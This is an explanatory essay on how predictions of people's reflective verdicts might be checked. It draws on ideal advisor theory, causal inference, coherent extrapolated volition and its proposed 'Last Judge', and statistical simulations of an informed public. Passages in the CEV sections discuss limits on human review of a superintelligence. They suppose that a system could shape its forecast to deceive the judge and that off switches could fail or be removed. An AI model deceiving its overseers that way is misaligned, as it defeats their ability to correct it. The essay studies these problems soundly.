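# Checking a model's predictions of people's reflective judgments without asking the people

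## What a reflective verdict is and why a prediction of one cannot be checked directly

A reflective verdict is the judgment a person would reach about a question under idealized conditions, such as full information, clear reasoning and ample time. Moral philosophers have used the idea for well over a century, mostly to explain what is good for a person or what makes an act right. In more recent practical proposals, a computer model would predict the reflective verdicts of a whole population, and a government or an AI system would act on the predictions. One such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a plan for a superintelligent AI to do roughly what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. Nobody ever reaches a reflective verdict, so nobody can check a prediction by comparing it with the actual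 verdict.

### One person and four quantities

Suppose a nurse called Ruth lives in a city that is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays. When a pollster asks if she supports the charge, she says no, because she drives to the hospital and it would cost her money. That answer is her stated view, O, which is what she says now, without special information or discussion.

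Suppose Ruth then joins a deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Over a weekend she learns that the plan exempts night shifts, and she hears from a father whose son has asthma. On Sunday evening she answers yes, and someone can record that answer. It is her considered judgment, D, the one she reaches after a real but limited period of information and discussion.

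But the weekend was short, nobody in the room knew what traffic would look like in ten years, one of the two economists was a much better speaker than the other, and Ruth was tired by Sunday. Her reflective verdict, R, is the judgment she would have reached with every relevant fact, no errors in reasoning and as much time as she liked. It might have been yes, no, or a preference for a different scheme. The last quantity, M, is a model's prediction of R, made from survey data and perhaps data about Ruth, without asking her the question.

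For the city as a whole, the same letters can stand for the share of residents in favour. D is not necessarily closer to R than O is. If the better speaker had the worse case, Ruth may have ended the weekend further from R than she was when the phone rang. It also matters which of the three a developer says the model predicts, because a telephone survey can test a model of O and a deliberative poll can test a model of D, but no survey can measure R.

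### Where the idea comes from

People often want things out of ignorance. In a post about ideal advisor theories on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An obvious solution is to consider what the person would want with better information. The post traces this idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered equating a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. *Against utilitarianism*, by gwern, summarizes Richard Brandt's 1979 version, which measures utility by how far the world satisfies the desires of one's fully informed self.

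This simple version gives the wrong answer in minor cases. Someone going to the cinema has reason to look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what their informed and error-free self would want the actual, uninformed person to want. The ideal self acts as an adviser, and Connie Rosati later named such views "ideal advisor theories".

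Ideal observer theories are related to advisor theories, but they concern right and wrong in general rather than one person's good. Roderick Firth's classic 1952 version holds that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and perceives everything, and he accepted that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that this idealizes too much and leaves it unclear how anyone could find out how the observer would react. His alternative builds on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and unbiased bystander whom people construct in their imagination from their experience of judging one another.

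Ruth's R shares a feature with each family. The self is her own, as in Railton, but the question is about a city and not just her own life.

Whether anyone could observe R also depends on how much idealizing goes into it. A philosopher might define full information modestly, as everything Ruth is capable of knowing; Kurt Norlin, reviewing Rosati's work, suggests a definition along those lines. The city could then come close to R, at great expense, by giving Ruth six months' paid leave, a library and access to any expert she wants to call, and asking for her verdict at the end. But R would still contain any mistakes that six months could not correct. People who propose acting on predicted verdicts usually want more idealizing than that, because the appeal of prediction is that it might reach conclusions people could never reach themselves. If R assumes information and reasoning beyond any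 human's, no one could ever observe it.

A second choice is whether R defines what is good for someone or only estimates it. Advisor theorists generally use it as a definition, while crazy88 and the co-author stress that extrapolation in AI design only has to give a reasonably accurate estimate. A passage by David Enoch (2005), which a reader quotes in the discussion of gwern's post, shows why this matters. A watch's owner has reason to keep the battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. A watch that tracks the time can also be wrong, and a second clock can expose the error. Part of Ruth's verdict can be checked in this way, because whether the charge would reduce traffic is a fact, and the city can run a pilot and count cars. The rest is about how much a nurse's wages should weigh against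 a child's lungs. If her reflective verdict itself settles that question, there is nothing independent to check it against.

### Whether there is only one R

So far Ruth has had a single reflective verdict, but she may have more than one. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the full-information approach to a person's good is unworkable, and some of its reasons apply here. A person's outlook changes over the years, so an idealized Ruth at thirty and an idealized Ruth at sixty may give conflicting advice, and choosing between them looks arbitrary. Sobel also held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make a person less able to judge the next. The most plausible remedy he could find was an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside a hundred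 others may be very different from having lived it. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes a more fundamental objection from Rosati. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, an advisor would have to appreciate both fully, and an advisor that changeable might have no personality left with which to prefer either. The order of learning could also matter. If Ruth studies the asthma figures before she meets the shopkeepers, the figures may affect how she interprets everything she learns afterwards, and eventually giving her all the facts may not undo that.

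If equally good ways of idealizing Ruth lead to different answers, there is no single R for a model to predict. That would be a worse problem than being unable to observe R, because better evidence could not help even in principle.

Norlin points out that Rosati never shows an ideal advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Both critics were also writing about ranking whole lives. A road charge is a narrower question, and Ruth's several advisors might disagree about how she should live but agree about the charge. One commenter on gwern's post adds that a definition of baldness can leave some cases undecided and still be a decent definition. Suppose every defensible way of idealizing the city's residents gives a share in favour between 55% and 75%. Then "a majority would approve" is true on all of them, while "70% would approve" is neither true nor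 false until somebody names a procedure. A developer could name one, such as the parliament that crazy88 and the co-author discuss, in which simulated selves from different times and paths of development vote and trade until they settle on an answer. This gives a single number, but that number depends partly on the voting rules. On questions like Ruth's, indeterminacy probably limits how precise claims about R can be, but doesn't make them all empty.

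### What a drug trial has and reflection lacks

It is tempting to reply that unobservable outcomes are nothing special, since medicine manages with them every day. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* has a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one, and nobody will ever see that. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome that person u would have under a treatment, and Y_c(u) for the outcome the same person would have under the control condition. The effect of the treatment on that person is

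Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

and nobody can observe both halves for one person.

Trials get round this by estimating the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each individual. The average effect is E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), where E stands for the average over everybody, and different people can supply the two averages. People who take the drug provide evidence about E(Y_t), and people who go without it provide evidence about E(Y_c). If doctors save the drug for the sickest patients, the average among those who took it will be a poor guide to how everyone would do on it. Random assignment makes it plausible that those who take the drug resemble everybody else, so their average can be used to estimate the average for all.

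The same method works for deliberation. A city could invite a random half of a sample to a weekend of briefing and discussion, ask both halves the road question afterwards, and estimate how much the weekend changes opinion on average. It would never learn what Ruth would have said if she had stayed at home, but for most purposes it would not need to.

A third group, people who have received ideal reflection, would be empty because nobody has ever received it. Random assignment can't help because we have no way to give it to anyone, so we will never have the data to estimate the average R. That average may still be a meaningful quantity, because Holland's framework requires only that each person could *potentially* receive each treatment, whether or not anyone can deliver it. But even that is doubtful if full information requires a mind no human could have.

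Holland describes another way round the problem, common in laboratories, which is to assume that things stay the same. A scientist who knows an instrument well assumes that it would respond today as it did yesterday. Someone could try this with reflection by running events of one, three and ten days. If opinion stops moving after the third day, perhaps it would stay put however long people went on. A plateau would be real evidence for this, but it may only mean that the organizers ran out of briefing material, and no event of finite length can rule out a later change of mind. Drug trials also rest on assumptions that nobody can test, as Holland notes, but they have outcomes from both groups to apply those assumptions to.

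### Splitting the error

Since D is observable and R is not, it helps to separate the part of a model's error that surveys can reach from the part they cannot. Adding and subtracting D gives an identity:

M − R = (M − D) + (D − R)

M − D is the gap between the model's prediction and people's considered judgments, which we can measure by asking people. No survey can measure D − R, the gap between those considered judgments and people's reflective verdicts.

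If the model predicts that 70% of residents would favour the charge on ideal reflection (M = 70%) and a deliberative poll finds 62% in favour (D = 62%), the measurable error is 8 percentage points. With 400 participants, the poll would itself have a 95% margin of sampling error of about 5 points either way. The total error depends on R, which nobody knows.

| If R were | M − D | D − R | M − R |
|---|---|---|---|
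| 50% | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 62% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 70% | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| 75% | 8 | −13 | −5 |

In the row for 70%, the model's prediction matches R exactly, but the audit records an 8-point error because the prediction differs from the answers of people who had not finished thinking. Whenever R is above 66%, the model is closer to R than the deliberative poll is, and a developer who lowered the prediction to 62% in response to the audit would make it less accurate.

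The poll alone cannot narrow the bounds on the model's total error. R is a share, so it lies between 0 and 100%, and a prediction of 70% can be at most 30 points too low or 70 points too high, both before and after the poll. Narrowing those limits also requires an assumption about how close considered judgments come to reflective verdicts, which the poll cannot test. If D is within 5 points of R, for example, then R is between 57% and 67%, and the model's prediction is between 3 and 13 points too high.

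Shares can also hide errors about individuals. A model could predict that 62% of people are in favour, match the poll exactly, and still be wrong about 76 people in every 100. This would happen if 38 of the 62 predicted supporters were opponents and all 38 predicted opponents were supporters. A real model is unlikely to be wrong that often, but a match between totals is still only weak evidence that it has predicted Ruth's verdict correctly.

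### The argument for continuing to ask

These points feed an argument that people who rely on such a model have to keep going back to the public:

1. Nobody can observe a reflective verdict.
2. A claim that a model predicts reflective verdicts accurately needs some check.
3. The only available check runs through the judgments of actual people.
4. People change, so a check made once goes out of date.
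5. Therefore, anyone who relies on the model must keep asking people.

Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) raises a serious objection to the second premise. It defends ideal observer theories against the charge that nobody could know what an ideal observer thinks. Kawall notes that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. We need a reliable method, not certainty. Requiring us also to know that we know starts a regress, and most philosophers of knowledge gave up that requirement long ago. This is a good answer to a demand for proof, so the second premise should not rest on such a demand.

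It is a weaker reason to do without checks. Zoologists found out which predictions about bats were reliable by watching bats, and there are no ideal observers to watch. If one developer's model puts R at 70% and another's puts it at 45%, both developers may call their methods reliable, and a city council needs some reason to believe one of them. Kawall himself relies on evidence from real people. He doubts that an ideal observer would care about obscure facts such as the motion of distant comets, because admirable people like Dorothy Day, the co-founder of the Catholic Worker movement, took no interest in them. He is inferring from what real people concluded, which is roughly the kind of evidence the third premise requires.

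Anyone who can test the model without questioning people can challenge the third premise. The premise also implies less than it may seem to, because a check that uses actual people's answers measures M − D. The fourth premise concerns drift, a change over time in what people would conclude that makes a previously accurate model wrong. Without new answers from people, the model's output looks the same whether or not drift has happened.

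The argument matters most to an instrumentalist, someone who holds that participation in collective decisions matters only for the results it produces. Many people disagree, perhaps because they think a city owes Ruth a say when she has to live under the rule, or because a vote treats her as the mayor's equal. On those views, even a flawless prediction of her verdict would be no substitute for asking her, so there would still be a reason to ask her if the argument failed. For an instrumentalist, a referendum on the road charge would only add cost and delay if the model were known to be accurate, so any reason to keep asking Ruth must come from what her answers could do for the results.

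## Coherent extrapolated volition and its proposed human check

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI system would predict the reflective judgments of everyone alive and act on whatever they agreed about. Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a superintelligence, once researchers had learned how to give such a system a goal and make it keep to it. He also tentatively suggested that one person look at the prediction before the system acts on it.

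### What the system would predict

In the essay's first example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Predicting Fred's volition here takes one fact about him and one about the boxes, and anyone can check the prediction by opening both boxes in front of him and seeing which one he takes.

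The next question for Fred is harder: what should the code of a benevolent AI look like? In this version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of schooling before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Nobody can find the answer by opening a box. Some predictions about him are still easy. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with them.

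For each person, the system would start with a complete readout of the brain, or an approximate model of the mind, and add everything else it knew, such as which box holds the diamond. It would then try to estimate what opinions the person would hold if someone put new knowledge into their mind, had them think for a year, and let them grow up for fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted this to be a question of simple fact, so that a good enough reasoner could approximate the answer.

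The extrapolation changes four things about people. They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They also think faster: someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought. They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at his own plan. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, people grow up together, because nobody forms their views alone, so the system has to predict people's conversations as well as their individual thinking.

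Researchers could test the first two changes on real people on a small scale, by showing Fred the diamond or giving the banana-hunter a week to think. The other two are much harder to test, because no one can reduce Fred's hatred and ask him again, or let a society mature for fifty years and then return it to its earlier state.

### When predictions count as agreement

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. A wish counts for more if the person holds it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It may also conclude that humanity doesn't want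 anything coherent, and it must not manufacture agreement by answering a different question.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement within two days, and said so in the same essay. He decided to leave them out of the starting procedure unless they could do no harm there, because requiring too much agreement might make it impossible to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

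He also thought that a population might be easier to predict than a person. An approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition in a perfect extrapolation, while leaving each person's answer uncertain. This is plausible if the errors about different people are unrelated, because they mostly cancel, but an error that affects everyone remains. For example, if a mistaken assumption about how people respond to long arguments adds 10 points to the predicted support for a proposal, the error is the same size whether the model covers a thousand people or six billion.

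### Spread, muddle and distance

The essay uses three measures, which Yudkowsky calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated volition is. It is low if you would predictably want a banana tomorrow, and higher if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain that you wanted it if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, you would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

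These measures limit what the system may do. Distance and spread weaken a command much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons no one alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If spread and muddle grow too high, the system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

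The asymmetry makes some errors less harmful, such as a mistaken warning about cheesecake. It helps less when doing nothing is harmful. Yudkowsky, for example, would want to reverse the background rule that people age, weaken and die, and a mistaken warning against doing so would lead to a great many deaths.

A more basic problem is that the model whose accuracy is in question computes all three measures. Suppose a model of Ruth's city predicts that 70% of residents would favour the road charge on ideal reflection, give or take 2 points, because it assumes that people eventually agree with whatever economists recommend. If they don't, the true figure might be 50%. Spread would still be small, because the model treats its assumption as certain. Muddle depends on how the model predicts you would react with and without the banana, and distance depends on how it predicts an explanation would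 go.

People can check some of the model's short-distance predictions. If the model predicts that Fred would readily agree with a judgment once it was explained to him, someone can explain it and find out. Developers could also collect 500 predictions of what groups of people will think after a week of study, each with a range that should contain the answer 99% of the time. About 5 answers should fall outside their ranges. If 60 do, the ranges are too narrow. Developers can also test the model's grasp of facts. *Position* (2026), which proposes building AI on a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, notes that extrapolation itself presupposes accuracy and competence. It argues that both can be checked against the world today, while CEV's output cannot.

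Yudkowsky expected the system to detect at least one kind of failure. If human moral judgment depended on something no computer could match, the system would be unable to predict people's judgments, and the project would fail early and harmlessly. That may well be right about judgments people actually make. But a model could predict those very well and still go wrong somewhere in the fifty imaginary years, without any actual verdict contradicting it.

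The rule about waiting for people to decide has a similar weakness. The system would leave a question to people when its confidence in the answer was low, so it would not refer questions on which it was confidently wrong. Catching these errors requires choosing some of the questions without relying on the model's confidence.

### The Last Judge

As a check on the system, Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers look at the extrapolated outcome before they set the system irrevocably in motion, or having them appoint a Last Judge to look at it for them. The judge would be someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would return a single bit, 1 or 0.

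The judge cannot ask for changes, because a judge who could do so would be personally deciding humanity's future. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." For similar reasons, he would allow the programmers about three attempts at a starting procedure, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen. Choosing one of three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the result. Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, on Arbital, gives another reason to limit the attempts. After a dozen, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

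One of Yudkowsky's correspondents worried that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that the design did not rule this out, but replied that the Last Judge, or whatever check a finished theory called for, would have to approve the outcome first.

But a judge from the present may misjudge a better future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others might be horrified that federal law had forced abolition on every state. Most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky thinks something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us too, however good things get, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

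If the judge returns a 0, the model may have predicted badly, or it may have predicted well and the judge has not done the reflecting that would make the outcome acceptable. The 0 does not distinguish between these cases. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* describes the judge as stopping the output if something has gone horribly wrong, "beyond mere future shock". That instruction is sensible, but to always follow it, the judge would already have to know which of their horrified reactions were mistakes.

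A veto is stronger evidence that a prediction is wrong when the judge rarely rejects good predictions. Suppose the model has an even chance of being wrong, and two possible judges would each reject 95% of wrong predictions.

| Judge | Rejects a correct prediction | Chance the model is wrong after a veto | Chance the model is wrong after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily shocked | 80% of the time | 54% | 20% |
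| Tolerant | 20% of the time | 83% | 6% |

A veto from the easily shocked judge raises the chance of error only from 50% to 54%. A veto from the tolerant judge is much stronger evidence of error, which is presumably why Yudkowsky wanted someone broad-minded.

The 95% figure is generous, however. A judge in 1800 might not have found it strange to read a prediction that slavery would still exist in 2000. When a model reproduces the prejudices of its time, its errors look normal to the judge, who is most likely to catch errors that lead to unfamiliar conclusions. If the tolerant judge rejected only 40% of wrong predictions, an approved prediction would still have a 43% chance of being wrong.

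Even a tolerant judge would face hard cases. Yudkowsky describes a future that respects the wishes of infants as they are, so that they develop into strange minds and never become human adults. The judge sees bereft parents, reads a wise-sounding philosophical justification, and has to decide whether to shut the system down. Yudkowsky thought he knew the answer, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

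### Whether to believe Fred or the model

The essay's general safety rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". The rule covers procedures, information and moral principles, and Yudkowsky also applies it to checking. The programmers should not start the system irrevocably until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at judging whether such a system works sensibly. This is easy to see in the example of the two boxes, but for a distant extrapolation the programmers would need a way to recognize judgment better than their own. Yudkowsky hoped that a future theory would establish what verification was sufficient and whether it had to include a Last Judge.

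Yudkowsky thinks the matter is much simpler between humans. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too inclined to meddle in each other's lives "for their own good". He does not think the same precautions suit a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

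Both reasons are mostly about results, so an instrumentalist can accept them. The first applies to any predictor of unknown reliability. A refusal from an ordinary person like Fred can refute only a short-distance prediction, which is that he will agree after an explanation. If he hears a fair explanation and still refuses, the prediction was wrong. At a medium or long distance, the model already predicts that today's Fred will refuse, so his refusal is no evidence against it.

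Even the modest claims would be hard to test once the system was running. Yudkowsky guessed that the system would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies rather than consult their extrapolated selves. Withholding the reasoning may be good for their independence, but it would also prevent Fred from hearing the system's explanation and rejecting it.

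### Whether the judge can see what is coming

A judge who looks at a predicted future also has to rely on the system to show it accurately. *Superintelligence 25*, a set of notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses a similar kind of review, in which a separate AI tells people what the main one will do. Bostrom had mentioned as a drawback that the project's sponsors might like the future they saw less than they had hoped and become less willing to defer to the system. According to the notes, this drawback hardly matters compared with a substantial chance of destroying the world.

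The notes express more doubt that the review would work. If the builders' values are so subtle that an AI has failed to learn them, the AI probably can't pick out the parts of the future that the builders would object to. It could do so only within a narrow range of ability, where it lacked some details of their values but knew where the gaps would show. The notes add that a team might review one AI for a short time before it took over, but that human review would not help much with trillions of AIs, each smarter and faster than a person.

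Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) makes a stronger claim, arguing that people cannot inspect a superhuman system's output and determine whether its consequences will be good. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold. A Last Judge has an easier job in one respect, because the judge looks at a future rather than a design, and a person can feel that a room is cold without understanding the machine that cooled it. But the judge sees only the system's own forecast of that future, and a system that understands its situation might choose what to show in order to deceive. *Position* describes how this could happen without malice. If a CEV system concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some benevolent deception, it would deceive people, possibly including the Last Judge.

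### When the judge is also a prediction

The judge from 1800 had reflected too little, so an obvious remedy is to extrapolate the judge as well and give the off switch to the result. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that this would not remove the urgent need to work out which goal an AI should have. The switch might fail because of an ordinary programming error, or reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal was right. Sensible people might also remove it if the judge kept vetoing the launch while a rival team was about to release something worse. A veto could mean that the goal was bad or that the judge was faulty, and they could reasonably choose the second explanation because it suited them, then launch without the judge.

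The post then supposes that the switch works perfectly. The designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is, and their procedure extrapolates something else built from the details of Steve's neurons. The result is very intelligent and knows exactly what has happened. Because it did not start out as a human, it feels uneasy about interfering with anything humans have begun, so it approves the launch of an AI that will hurt Steve. Steve would not have used the switch either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the AI's goal.

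Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't reliably help. The post imagines a mind called Dave, who approves of a procedure only if its outcome is Dave. The requirement favours minds like his. A properly extrapolated Steve might reject any procedure that favoured such minds, so the requirement would exclude him and could leave Dave to represent Steve. Asking what a better-informed Steve would say can't settle the matter either, because the disputed procedure defines the better-informed Steve.

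The post does not present these contrived cases as likely. It compares the extrapolated judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless. The comparison seems fair, because an extrapolated judge might catch a programming error that affected only the main system. But if both extrapolations rest on the same mistaken assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In terms of the four quantities, the judge's verdict would be another M.

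On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate the dilemma of whether to check a CEV system's output. If they had built such a system and looked at its output, they might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and overridden it. If they had refused on principle to look, an unforeseen fault might have turned their world into paperclips. He treats this as a trade-off between safety and the temptation to interfere, and suggests one possible approach, in which a single person looks at the output and answers 1 or 0. If the answer is 0, the programmers should receive no other information, and he suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that a 0 sets off. Looking could itself be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that damage the mind of anyone who sees them.

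Arbital has a different check for the possibility that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after reflection. The system extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes yes or no on the first result. If it votes no, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power, and holds a second vote. If that vote is also no, the system shuts down. No living person answers a question at any stage. The vote could stop a future that the contributors would hate on reflection, provided the system had extrapolated them correctly.

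By 2022 Yudkowsky thought CEV was far out of reach for a first attempt at advanced AI. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* describes a finished CEV system as safe to run without accepting any human input trying to stop it, because its goals would exactly match what people's extrapolated selves wanted. On that description, people would have to do any checking before starting the system.

The one recorded case of a person finding a serious fault in advance involved a fault in the rules, not in a prediction. In Bostrom's version of a parliament of extrapolated selves, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if bargaining fails. According to a note added to Arbital in 2023, Thomas Cederborg noticed that a small group of spoilers could exploit this rule. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven that anyone else would create is good. Without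 a deal, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand almost the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted that this was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator. Cederborg could find the fault by reading the rules and doing the arithmetic, without knowing anyone's reflective verdict.

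## Statistical models of what an informed public would want

Since the 1990s, political scientists have used ordinary surveys and regression to predict what a better-informed public would think. The people in their simulations know more about politics but are otherwise unchanged. This idealizes people far less than Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate humanity's volition, which no existing system can do. One researcher compared the simulated opinions with what the same people thought after real deliberation.

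### Simulating an informed public

The political scientist Larry Bartels used the method in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) to study six American presidential elections. Scott Althaus applied it to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, and then at book length in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003).

Researchers ask a sample of people whether they favour a policy, record traits such as age, income, education and religion, and give them a short politics quiz, with questions such as who the Speaker of the House is. They fit a regression that estimates how likely someone is to favour the policy, given their traits and quiz score. Then they recompute this probability for each person in the sample, with the quiz score set to the maximum and the traits unchanged. The average of the new probabilities is the simulated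 opinion of an informed public, and the difference between this average and the original survey result is the information effect.

With only one trait, a logistic regression could look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cX + dKX

Here p is the probability that someone favours the policy. K is 1 for a high quiz score and 0 for a low one, and X is 1 for drivers and 0 for non-drivers. The difference between high and low scorers is b among non-drivers and b + d among drivers.

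Suppose 1,000 residents of Ruth's city answer a question about the road charge. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Quiz score | People | In favour now | In favour if everyone scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | High | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Drivers | Low | 500 | 30% | 50% |
| Non-drivers | High | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Non-drivers | Low | 100 | 70% | 60% |
| Everyone | | 1,000 | 45% | 54% |

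The charge loses in the survey but wins in the simulation, with 54% in favour. The simulation assigns the opinions of high-scoring drivers to low-scoring drivers. Among everyone who did well on the quiz, 57.5% are in favour, but most of these high scorers don't drive, so counting only their answers would give drivers too little weight.

Knowledge is associated with more support among drivers and less among non-drivers, so some of the changes cancel out. The average person's probability moves up or down by 11 points, while total support moves by 9. The difference is larger in real data. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports averages from Althaus's book of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole. On nearly half of the questions about governance, the simulation changed what the public appeared to want. The simulated public was less conservative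 than the real one on social and environmental issues, and more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

Bartels found that in presidential elections, a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the simulated probability for an informed voter by about ten points on average. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels writes that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Still, the winner would have been the same in all six elections. Ahlstrom-Vij cites similar simulations that found a likely change of outcome in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

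### Letting the model decide elections

The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij describes a system he calls modelled democracy, in which the simulated result would decide elections. He presents the paper as a pilot study for the idea and doesn't argue for adopting it yet. He wants to deal with public ignorance while letting everyone keep the vote, which a competence test for voters would not do.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a simulated preference should count for more than a real vote because people's real preferences are their informed ones. His example is a voter who chooses a policy that cuts immigration, in the mistaken belief that this will help the economy. If the voter learned the truth and could choose again, they would choose differently, and would regret the first choice as a failure to act on what they really wanted. Someone could test whether the voter would choose differently by explaining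 the economics and offering the choice again. Modelled democracy instead infers the voter's informed choice from the votes of other people who already know more.

His illustration uses the British Election Study's 2017 face-to-face survey of 2,194 people, which covered how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. After dropping incomplete answers, he had 1,467 people, of whom 49.4% had voted Remain. With everyone's knowledge score set to the maximum, the model's estimate of the Remain vote is 54.5%, which is 5.1 points higher. Remain won 48.1% in the actual referendum, so a shift of that size would have reversed the outcome.

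Modelled democracy would still depend on asking people, and in some respects it would require more of them. Everyone would still vote, and their votes would be the model's input. Instead of marking a ballot, each voter would sit through a long interview about their preferences, background and political knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this would engage people more deeply than voting does now, and he cites research in which people accept laws more readily when they feel listened to. The interviews would also give the model fresh data at every election.

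But how much an answer counts depends on the regression. In the invented example, the 500 low-scoring drivers make up half the sample, and the simulation replaces their answers with the 50% support found among high-scoring drivers. The simulated result would still be 54% if all 500 changed their answers.

The regression in Ahlstrom-Vij's illustration is simpler. It has one knowledge effect for everybody and no term like dKX. Fitted to the same invented data, it gives 48.4% support instead of 54%, so the charge loses its majority. The answers of low scorers now affect the result, but not always in the direction they intend, and a voter who understood this might reasonably doubt that their answer was being properly counted. For example, if ten more low-scoring non-drivers say yes, simulated support falls to 46.6%, because the link between knowledge and support now looks weaker.

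In this example a standard statistical test would favour the version with separate effects, because the two groups differ so sharply. Smaller differences would be harder to detect in the British data, where the regression already estimates 67 parameters from 1,467 people.

### What a good fit leaves open

Ahlstrom-Vij ran the usual checks on his regression and found that it fits the reported votes well by a common measure and that no single respondent has an outsized influence on it. The link between knowledge and voting Remain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007), but that p-value implies that sampling error alone could still put the true shift anywhere from about 2 to 8 points. When he also let informed people abstain, Remain got 55%, and the predicted share of people voting rose from 87% to 93%.

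All of these checks concern how people voted given what they knew, but the model predicts how they would have voted had they known more, which the data don't record.

The method assumes that a low-scoring driver who learned more would come to think like the high-scoring drivers. But political knowledge isn't assigned at random, just as a drug isn't when doctors save it for their sickest patients. People who follow the news may be more patient or more trusting than their neighbours, and those traits may explain their opinions. A preference may also lead people to acquire the knowledge. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post that is mostly enthusiastic about the method, points out that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, probably because they already liked them. It considers this less of a problem in politics, since few people study international trade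 for fun.

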